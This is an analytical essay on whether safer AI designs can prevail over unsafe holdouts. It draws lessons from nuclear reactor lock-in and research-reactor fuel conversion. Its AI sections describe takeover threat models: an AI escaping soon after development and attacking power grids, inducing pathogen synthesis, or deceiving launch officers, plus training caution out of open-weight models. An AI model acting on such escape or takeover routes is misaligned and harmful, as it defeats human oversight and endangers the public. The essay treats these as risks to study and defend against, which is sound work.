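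An unsafe design can get built even if no developer is reckless. When well-meaning people act separately on imperfect knowledge, adding more of them raises the odds that one takes a harmful step by mistake. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies it to AI companies. If each of 20 conscientious developers independently has a 5% chance of misjudging an unsafe design as safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

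Developers also have to choose the safer design again with each generation of models. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025), a blog post that considers what would happen if nine labs built safe AGI and one didn't, argues that solving safety once won't be enough. If each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of choosing an unsafe design in each generation, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% for one generation and 39% over ten.

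These figures all depend on the assumption that developers choose independently, which they don't. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and face the same pressures. In the laboratory race, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had chosen it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers never coordinate. In the extreme case, where all 20 always make the same choice, if each has a 10% chance of building the unsafe design, the chance that anybody builds it is also 10%.

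In a less extreme example, there is an 80% chance that the industry stays calm, in which case each developer has a 1% chance of building the unsafe design, and a 20% chance that a race breaks out, in which case each has a 46% chance. Each developer's overall chance is still 10%. The correlation lowers the chance of at least one unsafe system from 88% to 35%, but raises the chance of five or more from 4% to about 20%. Something similar could happen if nearly every developer adopted the same supposedly safer design and it had a flaw they had all missed.

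Widespread adoption of the safer design can also make it more tempting for a developer to reject it, if the safer systems are slower and a faster one could win customers. Carlsmith writes that the cautious developers might then cut back on safety to keep up, or they might stay cautious and the least responsible developers could end up with the most powerful systems. He adds that more cautious developers may also have more resources, which would make the second outcome less likely.

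### How many developers could hold out?

Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build dangerously capable systems, more and more others will gain the ability unless somebody prevents it. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how fast this happens. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the models.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in ability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 estimate that open models are 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with the frontier within a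 year.

An open model that matches last winter's best system doesn't mean that thousands of people could have trained one. But a holdout may not have to. If a published model is capable enough, somebody can train away its caution and attach software that lets it act on its own. The number of possible holdouts could therefore jump from a handful of companies to anybody with the hardware, a few months after the leaders first reach a dangerous level. (The lag could lengthen if companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot in China stopped publishing their best models.)

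If the number of capable developers grows from 5 to 100 and each still has a 1% chance of building the unsafe design, the chance that at least one does rises from 5% to 63%. To keep it at 5%, each developer would have to become about twenty times less likely to build the unsafe design. Making the safer design cheaper might achieve that for companies that want to sell a good product, but it would do little to deter someone who wants to cause harm.

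### When one holdout is enough

Bostrom gives two examples that show the difference between harms that require many holdouts and harms that one holdout can cause alone. In the first, five semi-skilled people can make a small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism becomes a much greater threat, but most cities probably survive. In the second, five such people can make a biological agent in a year that would kill billions if released in one place. The work is no easier, but only one group has to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

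For harms like the small bombs, the relevant columns in the table are the average number of unsafe systems and the chance of five or more. Cutting each developer's chance of building an unsafe system from 50% to 10% helps a lot with these harms, because the chance of five or more unsafe systems falls from 99% to 4%. The same cut helps little with harms like the biological agent, for which the relevant column is the chance of at least one.

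*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) describes two ways an AI might try to take over. In one, it spends a long time working its way into the economy and perhaps the military, gains control of factories, and strikes only when people have come to depend on it. This would be difficult for a system with few customers, so widespread adoption of safer systems should leave fewer openings. In the other, an AI escapes during or soon after development and attacks at once, for instance by disabling power grids or getting somebody to synthesize a known pathogen. This requires no customers, so a little-known unsafe system could be as dangerous as a famous one.

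Society can try to limit the harm any one attack can do. Dynomight calculates that if Americans were spread evenly across the continental United States, the country's most powerful nuclear warhead would have only about 1,200 people within its zone of heavy damage. Manhattan is about 670 times as crowded as that. But dispersal would be ruinously expensive, and a clever AI adversary could adapt to it. If people split into separate groups of five million to stop a virus from spreading, the AI could design a virus that birds carry.

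### Can safe systems guard against unsafe ones?

If some developers are likely to reject the safer design, perhaps safe AI can protect everybody from them. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio suggested using AIs with no goals of their own as monitors that would reject dangerous inputs to or outputs from untrusted agents.

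Adding a monitor to an agent is a smaller change for developer B than replacing the agent, so some developers who would otherwise refuse might accept it. But the monitor protects the world from an agent only if whoever runs the agent installs it. To protect themselves from other agents, potential victims would have to screen incoming requests with their own monitors. For example, a bank could screen payment instructions, and a DNA manufacturer could screen orders. Such a monitor can block a dangerous request, but it can't act against the system that sent it.

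Dynomight considers a more ambitious *guardian*, an AI that protects people from any dangerous AI that comes later, and argues that the usual ways of making an AI safe would also make it a bad guardian. A dangerous AI without limits would outsmart a guardian with limited abilities. A guardian that only follows orders would lose to an agent that acts on its own, and one that only answers questions couldn't even beat that agent at StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game. A guardian isolated from the outside world couldn't stop the agent from stealing nuclear launch codes. Even without these limits, a guardian would lose if some other safety method made it slower or less intelligent than an unrestricted rival.

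Dynomight sees three ways around this. The guardian could prevent anyone else from building an AI, by whatever means necessary. It could have such a long head start that nobody catches up. Or the most effective safe AI could be as effective as the most effective AI of any kind, meaning the safety tax would be zero.

This argument is convincing if the guardian and the holdout have equal resources, but the guardian may have many more. Suppose that 20 developers have equal resources, that safety restrictions reduce each defender's effectiveness by 30%, and that the defenders can pool their efforts. If 19 of them defend against one holdout, they have 13.3 times its strength (19 × 0.7), so they can defend against it successfully even if attack is ten times as easy as defence. If nine developers choose the unsafe design, as they would on average in the race described above, the other eleven have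 a combined strength of 7.7 against the unsafe developers' 9, and they lose even if attack is no easier than defence.

So a large shift in adoption may help more than the holdout formula suggests, because it can greatly improve the odds of withstanding a holdout even though it barely changes the chance that one exists. The example assumes that many weaker systems can make up for being less intelligent, which may be wrong if the unrestricted system is far cleverer than any of them. It also assumes that the holdout is an ordinary developer. A holdout with the resources of ten others would reduce the defenders' advantage from 13.3 times its strength to 1.33 times.

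An early start helps only if the defenders can finish their work before the holdout catches up. By Epoch's figures, they would have about half a year between the first closed model with a new cyber capability and an open model that matches it. That may be enough to find and fix flaws in software that updates itself, but it won't be enough for much critical infrastructure. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), software there can go unpatched for years or even decades because the systems can't stop running or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

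### Is attack easier than defence?

There is no general answer. Barten and Martin say that attackers have often won historically, because a defender has to secure many weak points and an attacker needs only one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that defence has historically had the advantage in general military contexts. The two claims may not be about the same thing, since "offense-defense balance" can refer to how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are or how tempting it is to start one. The 2025 paper suggests asking instead which way AI will shift the balance.

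In biology, the outlook for defenders is poor. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that creating and releasing an engineered pathogen would take less time than developing a cure for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study finding that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up attacks.

Defensive work can help attackers. The code for a Firefox security fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, to turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would solve this problem, but better AI for finding flaws won't solve it by itself, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw.

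Defenders also have to obey the law. An unsafe AI could hack into servers and pay people with stolen money, while the people responsible for a defensive AI would be liable if it did the same. Barten and Martin consider the legal forms a defensive AI could take. A private security AI could do little outside its clients' own systems. A police AI could act only in its own country and only after the other system had broken a law. A military AI might start a war by acting abroad. These limits make Dynomight's first way out, a guardian that stops everyone else from building AI, hard to carry out legally unless governments authorize it. Lawful defenders do have advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities.

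Barten and Martin also worry that an attacker who wins in a single field, such as biological weapons, could defeat the whole defence. The formula for holdouts applies again, with fields of attack in place of developers. With six fields and a 95% chance of defending each, the chance that at least one defence fails is 26%. Layers of defence lower the risk. If each of three independent safeguards stops 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three. With three such layers in all six fields, the chance of a breach falls to about 5%. But an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness that the layers share.

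Threatening to retaliate is unlikely to stop the developers who don't choose the safer design. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence doesn't work against rogue actors such as terrorists. If advanced AI spreads to them, the paper says, society has to defend against each offensive technology, which may be impossible for some of these technologies.

Nuclear weapons may be one of them. In a comment on Barten and Martin's essay, Seth Herd says he sees them as the biggest risk and recommends Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for its discussion of them. Because the arsenals already exist, a holdout's AI would only have to cause a launch, perhaps by deceiving the people in charge. After a launch, more compute might not help the defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States spent heavily during the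 Cold War on a shield against nuclear missiles but never built an impenetrable one. A guardian would do better to help secure the launch systems beforehand, and a safe system without goals of its own could assist with that.

Herd thinks defences like those Barten and Martin propose could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents new strategies, so they would add months or years of safety. He thinks this extra time might be crucial, but that in the long run the only workable options are probably to stop dangerous AI from spreading or to have somebody benevolent take control. Barten replied that there is no consensus on whether attack or defence would win, and that people should prepare for both outcomes.

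## Did safer reactor designs displace more dangerous ones?

The evidence on adoption so far comes from mathematical models, a small experiment and about two years of company conduct. Nuclear power has a much longer record. Since the 1950s, governments and electricity companies have chosen hundreds of times among several kinds of reactor, some arguably safer than others.

A nuclear power station makes steam with the heat from splitting uranium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and keep a chain reaction going. In most reactors a *moderator*, such as water or graphite, slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. A *coolant* carries the heat away, usually under high pressure, so it has to flow inside either one thick steel *pressure vessel* or many narrow tubes. The whole reactor may sit inside a *containment*, a massive steel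 and concrete structure meant to hold in radioactive material if everything else fails.

A reactor's safety depends heavily on what happens when it loses its coolant. Even after the chain reaction stops, the fuel keeps giving off heat and can melt if that heat isn't removed.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | What holds the coolant | If the coolant escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water (most Western reactors and the Soviet VVER) | Ordinary water | The same water | One large vessel | The chain reaction dies down, but leftover heat can melt the fuel |
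| Heavy water (Canada's Candu) | Water made with a heavier form of hydrogen | Heavy water in a separate circuit | Hundreds of tubes | Power rises somewhat until the reactor shuts down; the moderator still absorbs some heat |
| Gas-graphite (early British and French reactors) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | One large vessel | The fuel heats up slowly, because the graphite absorbs heat |
| RBMK (the Chernobyl type) | Graphite | Ordinary water | About 1,700 tubes | The chain reaction speeds up |

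### How light water won

Light-water reactors dominate the industry. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this to *lock-in*, in which a technology dominates because people adopted it early, even where a better one exists.

In 1955, experts judged about 100 types of reactor to be not obviously impractical, and in 1958 they were still seriously considering about 12. Cost estimates didn't help much in choosing among them. In a 1954 survey that Cowan cites, the estimated cost of electricity was 6.4 and 6.8 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour for two kinds of light-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. According to the survey, even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

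The US Navy was the first to choose a reactor design, and it chose one for submarines that could stay underwater without needing air for a diesel engine. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, settled on light water before engineers had finished studying the alternatives. Water suited a cramped hull because it acted as both moderator and coolant and also shielded the crew from radiation, as the former Los Alamos chemist Cheryl Rofer (2015) explains in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, but replaced it with a light-water one after a few years.

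In December 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that he wanted to put nuclear power to peaceful use. The fastest way to do this was to adapt a naval design. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted to do more research first but didn't get its way. Rickover's team built the country's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, in less than four years. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, while Westinghouse and General Electric had completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

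All this construction gave light water a lead that was hard to close, because engineers learn from every plant they finish. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cuts the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cuts it by another 4%. Suppose that a light-water plant cost 100 units at first and that a rival design would have cost 90. After two light-water plants, the next one costs about 84, so a company that needs a single plant buys light water. If somebody had built two of the rival plants, the next would have cost about 76. But no company wants to pay extra for an early plant so that later buyers can have cheaper ones. (The starting costs are invented.)

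Ignorance has a similar effect. Cowan's doctoral thesis treats choosing a technology like playing a slot machine with several arms. The gambler learns only about the arms he pulls, so he may settle on a decent one and never find out that another pays better.

General Electric and Westinghouse then added to light water's lead by selling reactors below cost. They offered *turnkey* contracts, which fixed the price before construction and made the manufacturer pay for any overrun. In 1963 General Electric promised that one such plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, would produce electricity for 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year before. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the two companies lost heavily on 14 turnkey plants. But electricity companies concluded from the low prices that light water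 was cheap, and many later ordered plants without a fixed price.

Electricity companies ordered reactors far larger than those they had experience with. In 1968, the average reactor on order was designed to produce 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor that had been running for at least a year produced 200. The Department of Energy says that actual cost figures became available only after electricity companies had ordered most of the plants that exist today, so buyers had little chance to sort better designs from worse ones.

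Europe followed the United States in adopting light water reactors. The American government subsidised reactors there, but only types that had been tested in the United States. France had hoped that the rest of Europe would adopt its own gas-graphite reactor, but eventually switched to light water. According to Cowan, American companies took Europe's willingness to abandon its own technology as a sign that light water must be good, and Europeans drew the same conclusion from the rush of American orders.

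### Was light water really the worse choice?

Cowan thinks gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors had safety advantages over light-water reactors. Gas can't boil away as water can, and a large mass of graphite warms up slowly, so operators have longer to respond when cooling fails. In a Candu, the coolant runs through hundreds of separate tubes, and a break in one loses much less coolant than a break in a single large vessel would. Heavy-water reactors had also been more reliable on average. But Cowan admits that the evidence that light water is inferior is not conclusive.

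That admission matters for the lock-in thesis. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who have criticised lock-in stories in other industries, argue that the survival of an inferior technology is a real failure only if people could have known that another was better and that switching would repay its cost. The reactor case probably doesn't meet that condition. Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive. Nobody could observe that in the 1950s, and the cost estimates of the time didn't reveal it.

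Britain's experience gives his thesis some support, though. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades. Its advanced model had a troubled start, but from the mid-1980s it looked more reliable than other types. By then the government had already decided to switch to light-water reactors.

Rofer blames a government decision as well as the market. In about 1968 Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who directed reactor research at the Atomic Energy Commission, put all of his division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder. The national laboratories stopped working on other designs, and soon they also stopped researching what happens when a light-water reactor loses its coolant. Rofer thinks improvements from this research might have come in time to prevent the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. This is speculative, but it suggests that a country that stops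 investigating alternatives may also stop investigating the faults of the design it has chosen, a danger that Cowan's account leaves out.

Rofer writes that the 1960s experiments with now-abandoned reactor designs were "barely proof of concept", contrary to what some promoters now claim. If she is right, many of the alternatives were not yet feasible when light-water reactors won out. Gas-graphite and Candu reactors were feasible, since several countries had them running.

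Western companies made light water reactors safer mostly by adding safety features to them. Regulators had wanted reactors far from cities, but electricity from remote sites was too expensive to compete, so engineers studied strong containments as another form of protection. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The RBMK* notes that the containment at Three Mile Island held in virtually all the radiation even though much of the fuel had melted. Operators could add that protection without giving up the design they knew.

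### Why the Soviet Union built the RBMK

The Soviet Union developed the light-water VVER alongside the more dangerous RBMK. *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (Högselius and Klüppelberg, 2024) traces both to military work. The VVER grew out of a submarine reactor that Soviet engineers had modelled on an American design, and the RBMK came from the graphite reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

Officials chose both the RBMK and the VVER for mass construction in the second half of the 1960s. In *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983), Semenov, a senior International Atomic Energy Agency official who had worked at the first Soviet nuclear power station, gives several reasons for choosing the RBMK. Existing factories could make its main parts, whereas other designs needed new factories with special equipment. And because the RBMK had no large pressure vessel, manufacturing and transport did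 not limit its power. A VVER's vessel had to travel by rail, so tunnels and bridges limited its size.

Manufacturing capacity continued to favour the RBMK after the first orders. The government planned the two types in roughly equal numbers and built a dedicated plant for VVERs at Volgodonsk, but the plant had trouble getting into production. VVER construction slowed, and the RBMK's share grew. In 1980, RBMKs generated 64.5% of Soviet nuclear electricity. The VVER was feasible throughout, and the Soviet Union was building VVERs, but it couldn't make them fast enough to get the electricity it wanted.

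Price may have mattered less than people often suppose. The historian Sonja Schmid (2021) argues that the RBMK was far from cheap, either at the time or since. Its main advantage seems to have been that Soviet industry could start building it at once.

Semenov also thought the design was safe. An RBMK has more than a thousand separate cooling circuits, and he wrote that this made a serious loss-of-coolant accident "practically impossible". Three years later, in April 1986, an RBMK at Chernobyl exploded. Its power had surged out of control during a test, without a pipe bursting first. The surge happened partly because of the reactor's *positive void coefficient*, which means that the chain reaction speeds up when cooling water is lost or turns to steam. The water absorbs neutrons, and the graphite moderator stays in place when the water goes. In a light-water reactor, the water is the moderator,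 so losing it slows the reaction. The RBMK had no full containment, and its partial system could not withstand the explosion.

Semenov's argument about separate tubes is much like Cowan's for the Candu. It may be sound for burst pipes, but it has little bearing on the other ways a reactor can fail. The RBMK also had a safety advantage over other reactors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory notes that the RBMK's core produces little heat for its size, so it can go without electric power for up to an hour with no expected damage to the fuel. Ranking whole designs by safety is harder than comparing single features, and the RBMK combined a moderator and a coolant that were each acceptable in other reactors but unsafe together.

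The VVER had safety problems too. Its standard early model, the VVER-440, lacked the containment usual in the West. Its designers expected a break in a main cooling pipe to release large amounts of radioactivity, so planners had to keep the reactor away from densely populated areas. A later version of the VVER-440 was safer, and the larger VVER-1000, which first ran in 1980, had a full containment. Soviet planners in 1970 were therefore choosing between a dangerous reactor and a somewhat less dangerous one. Ten years later the difference was much greater, but the RBMK programme already had factories, trained staff and half-built plants, and it continued.

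The Soviet Union exported only the VVER. *Soviet Energy Technologies* describes the VVER-440 as the model exported to Eastern Europe and Finland, and Argonne National Laboratory says that no RBMK operates outside the former Soviet Union. Finland had its two VVER-440s built with a Western-style containment. So even a small country could get a safer version of a Soviet reactor by insisting on one before signing the contract.

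### What got rid of the RBMK

Chernobyl ended most plans for new RBMKs, but it didn't end construction at once. A unit already under construction at Smolensk entered service in 1990. A more heavily modified one at Kursk, which reportedly no longer had a positive void coefficient, stayed under construction for decades and was never finished. Engineers fitted the existing reactors with faster control rods and other improvements. The three surviving units at Chernobyl kept running because Ukraine needed the electricity. The last one shut down in December 2000, after Western governments had promised aid.

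Lithuania had inherited two large RBMKs at Ignalina, which supplied most of its electricity. The European Union made closing them a condition of membership. Lithuania shut one at the end of 2004, the year it joined, and the other at the end of 2009, with the EU paying much of the cost of dismantling them. In a 2008 referendum, a large majority of those who voted wanted to keep the second reactor running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

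Slovakia and Bulgaria had to accept similar terms for their oldest VVER-440s, while the EU let newer VVERs in the region keep operating. The EU based these decisions on how safe it judged each model to be, so it treated models within the supposedly safer VVER family differently.

Russia had no such conditions to meet, and several of its RBMKs are still running forty years after Chernobyl. World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* says that these have undergone major modifications. Russia is replacing them with VVERs, a safer design, but only as they wear out. The first RBMK near Leningrad started up in 1973 and closed in 2018.

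Lithuania replaced Ignalina's output with imported electricity rather than a safer reactor, and it never built the new nuclear station it had planned. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, finds a similar pattern more widely. Accidents have led governments to cancel projects and tighten rules, but he sees no sign that they pushed governments or electricity companies to choose anything other than light-water reactors. He thinks a loss of confidence in those reactors would probably end nuclear power before it led anyone to build a different kind.

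Lindberg, who largely shares Cowan's view of lock-in, adds that regulation can entrench the winning design. Officials wrote and refined the rules while light water was becoming dominant, so the rules often describe in detail how a light-water reactor should work. A company with an unusual design has to show that it meets requirements meant for light-water reactors, even if its design is safer. This is a particular problem in countries that follow the detailed and legalistic American approach.

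### Reactors that cool themselves

After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, designers put a lot of work into *passive* safety. A passively safe reactor relies on gravity, natural circulation and stored energy for its essential safety functions, rather than on pumps that need electricity. For example, water can drain onto an overheating reactor from a tank above it. This protects against the kind of accident that later happened at Fukushima, where a tsunami knocked out the power for the pumps.

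The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) compared ten designs that manufacturers were offering around 1990. According to the manufacturers, five could cool the core in an emergency, remove leftover heat and cool the containment, all by passive means. Two of these were light-water reactors of about 600 megawatts. Of the other three, one was cooled by helium, one by liquid sodium and one by water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons.

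Only one of the five, a light-water design, has become a commercial reactor in anything like its original form. Westinghouse found no buyers for its 600-megawatt AP-600, so it enlarged the design to about 1,100 megawatts and sold it as the AP1000. Six AP1000s are operating, four in China and two at Vogtle in the US state of Georgia, out of more than 400 power reactors worldwide. According to the Breakthrough Journal, no others have been completed.

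Cost is the main reason. Around 1990, American electricity companies wanted a 600-megawatt passive plant to take at most 42 months from first concrete to commercial operation, and an ordinary 1,300-megawatt plant at most 54. The first new reactor at Vogtle took more than ten years, and the two new reactors there cost over $30 billion together. According to the Breakthrough Journal, the West is unlikely to match what China paid for its four reactors of the same design, and China has changed the design significantly for later plants.

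The safety principle itself has worked in tests. In April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, operators of an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho disabled its automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. As the core heated up, it expanded and let more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction died down without anyone intervening. In a second test that day, they cut off the system that carried the reactor's heat away, with the same result. In 2023, engineers at Shidaowan in China cut the power to the cooling systems of two helium-cooled reactors. Both cooled down without emergency systems or any action by the operators.

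These reactors are small, which is partly why the tests succeeded. The pair at Shidaowan together produce about 200 megawatts of electricity, less than a fifth of the output of one AP1000. A small core sheds its leftover heat through its surface more easily than a large one. But electricity companies have historically wanted large reactors because they expected them to be cheaper per unit of power. If they are right, keeping a reactor small enough to be safe in this way makes its power more expensive, and a successful test does not reduce that extra cost.

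How common passive safety is among reactors under construction depends on how strictly it is defined. Only a minority rely on passive systems for all their essential cooling, as the AP1000 does, and most of those are Chinese versions of that design. Many more, including Russia's VVER-1200 and China's Hualong One, use pumps in ordinary emergencies and have passive systems as a backup. If these count, probably more than half of the reactors under construction have passive safety. Nearly all of them use light water, so passive safety has spread mainly as an addition to the dominant design, much as containment did earlier.

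Supporters of more radical designs hope these will soon be cheaper than light-water reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American electricity producer, estimates that the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor will cost about two-thirds as much as an AP1000, according to the Breakthrough Journal. Nobody has finished building a Natrium, and the history of light-water reactors is a reason for caution about prices quoted before construction. The Cato Institute, in a review from autumn 2025, expects the current wave of new reactors to fail as the previous one did. Lindberg suggests that developers of an unfamiliar design should first gain experience in uses where light-water reactors are weak, such as industrial heat or waste management, before competing to supply electricity.

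In AI, an early customer with money and urgent needs, such as a defence ministry, could play the Navy's role. Good timing would mean having a safer design ready before developers have spent years refining the usual kind of agent. Cost corresponds to the safety tax, and factory capacity to the code, chips and skills that developers already have. Chernobyl corresponds to a disaster that people can trace to one design, and Lithuania's accession terms to a regulator that lets developers into a large market only if they give up that design.

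## What happened when governments offered a safer nuclear technology in exchange for a dangerous one?

The European Union got Lithuania to close its RBMKs by making closure a condition of membership. Governments have also bargained more directly, by developing or supplying a safer nuclear technology so that someone would give up a dangerous one. In the three cases below, the danger was that someone would make a bomb, not that a reactor would melt down.

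A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to at least 20% in HEU and to less than 20% in low-enriched uranium (LEU). In practice, nobody can make a weapon from LEU without enriching it further.

### A new fuel for research reactors

Research reactors don't generate electricity; they produce neutrons for studying materials and for making radioactive isotopes that hospitals depend on. Most research reactors built before the late 1970s used highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel, some of it enriched to 93%, a level suitable for a bomb. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (2016) notes that these reactors, especially those at universities, are lightly guarded compared with weapons facilities.

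In 1978 the United States began a programme to replace highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel with low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel. The main difficulty was fitting enough uranium into the space the old fuel had occupied. An operator needs about 108 grams of uranium at 93% enrichment to get 100 grams of uranium-235, but about 506 grams at 19.75%, nearly five times as much. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*, Thomas Hanlon of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares this to making an espresso of the usual strength, in the usual cup, with fewer grains of coffee.

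Engineers therefore had to pack uranium into the fuel more densely. A compound of uranium and silicon was dense enough for many reactors. In *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that now runs the programme, lists this compound among its earlier successes.

### Operators who could switch and didn't

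According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, 39 of the 105 reactors in the programme had converted to low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel by 2004. Conversion was already technically feasible for another 35. So after a quarter of a century, only a little over half of the 74 reactors that could feasibly use LEU fuel were using it.

Their operators had little to gain from switching. At best, the new fuel worked as well as the old one, and changing it required a new safety review. The safety tax was modest, but the operator's own expected loss from keeping the dangerous fuel was also modest, because most of the harm from stolen HEU would fall on other people.

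The United States made switching more attractive by paying for much of the fuel development and, from 1996, by taking back used American fuel so that operators didn't have to store it. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes the return programme as an incentive to convert. By the end of 2014 the programme had removed 1,264 kg of American HEU, and a parallel effort had sent 2,121 kg of Russian HEU back to Russia.

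In 2004 the Energy Department combined conversion, fuel removal and security in a single initiative. Operators had converted about 1.5 reactors a year until then, but converted 3.6 a year over the next five years, mostly with fuels that already existed. This is good evidence that effort and money mattered as well as feasibility, though fear of nuclear terrorism after September 2001 may also have made governments more willing.

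### Pressure from the supplier

The United States also had leverage over operators that depended on it for HEU. A 1992 law allows it to export HEU for a reactor only if no suitable LEU fuel exists yet, the operator has promised to switch when one does, and the United States is actively developing one for that reactor.

Belgium's BR2 reactor shows how this works. In a press release, the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (2023), a research group at the University of Texas, says it told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that BR2 could convert from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to low-enriched uranium (LEU) by 2026. In May 2023 the NRC withheld part of Belgium's request for HEU on those grounds. The operator has since asked the Belgian regulator for permission to start using LEU (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel*, 2026),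 and by September it had submitted its safety assessment (gHale, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, 2026).

Pressure of this kind fails if the operator can find another supplier. In the 1990s, long after the American programme began, Germany designed its FRM II reactor near Munich to use highly enriched uranium (HEU), despite American objections. It bought the uranium from Russia. The reactor's 2003 licence required a switch to less enriched fuel by the end of 2010, but only if a suitable fuel was available. None was, so FRM II still uses HEU.

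### How many reactors have converted?

NNSA's headline figure combines conversions with shutdowns, which makes the substitute look more successful than it was. The table separates them.

| Period | Reactors converted to LEU | HEU reactors shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 2004 | 39 | Not counted |
| 2004–2008 | 18 | 6 |
| 2009–2014 | 9 | 17 |
| Total by April 2016 | 68 | 26 |
| Total by February 2020 | 71 | 28 |

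The National Academies found that very few of the reactor shutdowns resulted from efforts to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The reactors were obsolete, no longer needed or too expensive to run. Seven of the 17 that closed in 2009–2014 were in Russia, and two of those had powered an icebreaker.

NNSA's more recent total of 109 consists of 104 research reactors, converted or shut down, and five facilities that make medical isotopes. The NNSA (2024) announced the 110th that November, when Kyoto University converted one core of its Critical Assembly, a low-power facility for testing reactor designs. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) reports the conversion of the facility's two other cores. These last two additions to the count followed more than a decade of work.

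NNSA also counts a reactor as converted once its operator has inserted a single LEU fuel assembly, even if the rest of the core is still HEU. The University of Michigan's reactor counted as converted in 1981, but its used HEU stayed on campus until October 1987. The National Academies concluded that the threat from that fuel had hardly changed for almost six years.

The latest worldwide figure for reactors still using HEU is 72, which NucNet, a nuclear news agency, attributed to the IAEA in February 2020. The National Academies gave the same number four years earlier, so the 2020 figure may be partly out of date. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) counted 32 HEU-fuelled research facilities in Russia, over 40% of the world's civilian total.

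### Why the remaining reactors are harder to convert

FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion* lists eight high-performance reactors outside Russia that still run on highly enriched uranium: five in the United States and one each in Belgium, France and Germany. According to FRM II, nobody has converted a reactor like it as of 2026.

These reactors are built to produce very intense neutron beams or to test materials under extreme conditions, so their operators care a lot about any loss of performance. The reactors need a fuel even denser than silicide. An alloy of uranium and molybdenum, scattered as particles through aluminium, looked promising until late 2004, when some test plates swelled and burst. Improved versions also fell short around 2013. Engineers then concentrated on a solid foil of the alloy. FRM II's operators expect this foil to reduce its neutron flux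 by at most 10%, averaged over its instruments, and have made that limit a condition of converting.

More money wouldn't necessarily speed this up, because each round of irradiation tests takes roughly four to six years from design to final examination and depends on the results of the one before. In 2009 the Energy Department expected to finish the whole programme by 2018, but by 2016 its target was 2035. The National Academies blamed part of the delay on poor planning, because the developers had not involved the companies that would have to manufacture the fuel. The developers had shown that some fuels could work in a reactor before anybody knew how to produce them reliably or what they would cost.

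Conversion is continuing slowly. In June 2026, the agenda for NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) still included qualifying the new fuel for three American reactors. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Framatome has made the first two full-size plates for FRM II, using depleted uranium, which can't fuel the reactor. The next tests, with LEU, are due in 2028. Bavaria pays for carrying out the conversion and shares the cost of the research with the German government, with some help from the EU.

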